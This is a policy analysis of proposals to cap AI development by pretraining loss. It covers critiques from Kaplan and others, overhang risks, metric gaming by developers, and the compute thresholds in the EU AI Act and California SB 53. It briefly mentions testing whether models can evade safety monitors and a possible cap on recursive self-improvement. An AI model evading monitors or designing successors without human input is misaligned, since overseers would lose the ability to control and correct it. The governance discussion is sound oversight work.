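Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees problems with using it as a limit. He argues that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's measure would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on AECI.

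Kaplan also worries that developers might respond to a cap by pretraining smaller models and relying more heavily on RL, which could be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that RL has alignment problems of its own. A developer could also use better pretraining methods to reach the permitted loss with less compute, then use the compute saved for RL.

These objections apply most clearly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's wording includes other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues report that he named advances outside pretraining as a challenge for his proposal. He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how central loss should be than about whether it is sufficient.

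Faisal reports that Kaplan wants three measures instead of a single cap: a capability score taken after RL, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Third-party auditors inside the companies would check the figures. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has separately proposed that when companies train a model that advances the frontier, they wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

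How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how far RL can take existing pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that these models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further post-training (the stages after pretraining). Such researchers could then probably build more capable systems without breaking the limit. There is some evidence against this. Khatri's team found that a larger model had a higher ceiling in RL, and Shen's team found that better pretraining increased the return on RL. Neither study shows where the ceiling is for a frontier model, and the companies haven't published the RL curves that might show it.

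### Unused progress and ways to cheat

Even if a limit held, researchers could keep improving pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use to train a better model. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. Someone could leak or steal the methods, and a company could use them all at once if the limit ended or the company chose to break the rules.

A rough calculation gives the possible size of the jump. If algorithms improved threefold a year during a two-year limit, a company would be nine times as efficient when it ended. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.15, this would cut reducible loss by 28% in a single training run. If available training compute had also grown fourfold a year, the cut would be 53%. The real jump could be smaller, because researchers would not have been able to test their methods at the scale where they planned to use them, and some promising ideas might fail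 there.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They also argue that regulators or companies could raise the limit gradually. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Other kinds of limits also leave an overhang. For instance, a company that moves chips from capabilities research to other work can move them back.

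In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raises the same objection and prefers a cap on compute. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Pachocki's plan depends on such evidence, since it requires a developer to reach a safety milestone before going further.

A developer might also raise a model's measured loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss on any text containing that letter would be infinite, because loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns, which here is zero. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler versions would be harder to spot. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. They would also need a rule for ordinary changes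 that happen to raise loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

### Thresholds in existing law

Existing frontier AI laws use training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties, but they do not cap it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute was attractive to lawmakers. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can tell who is able to do them, and scaling laws give a rough idea of what a run will produce. The duties then fall on a few rich companies rather than ordinary users. This approach works only as long as more capable models need more training compute.

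As Caputo described it in early 2025, Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited resources a clear cutoff.

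A US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, passed later that year, uses the same threshold and counts fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. California was still working out the details in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) offered advice on implementing the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and that all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

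Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so they fall below California's compute threshold even though some advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still have duties under the law if any of its models exceeds the threshold. The EU's threshold is lower and covers more models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the compute of the EU threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. Counting RL compute in the total doesn't fully solve this, because early RL, such as o1's, produced large gains with little compute. Compute used to run a finished model, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run with 10,000 agents, isn't training compute.

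California may add rules that depend less on the size of a training run. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published in November 2026, recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human input. The proposals are not law. To enforce a cap on recursive self-improvement, the state would need to know how much of a company's research AI is doing. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for how much AI was speeding up the company's research.
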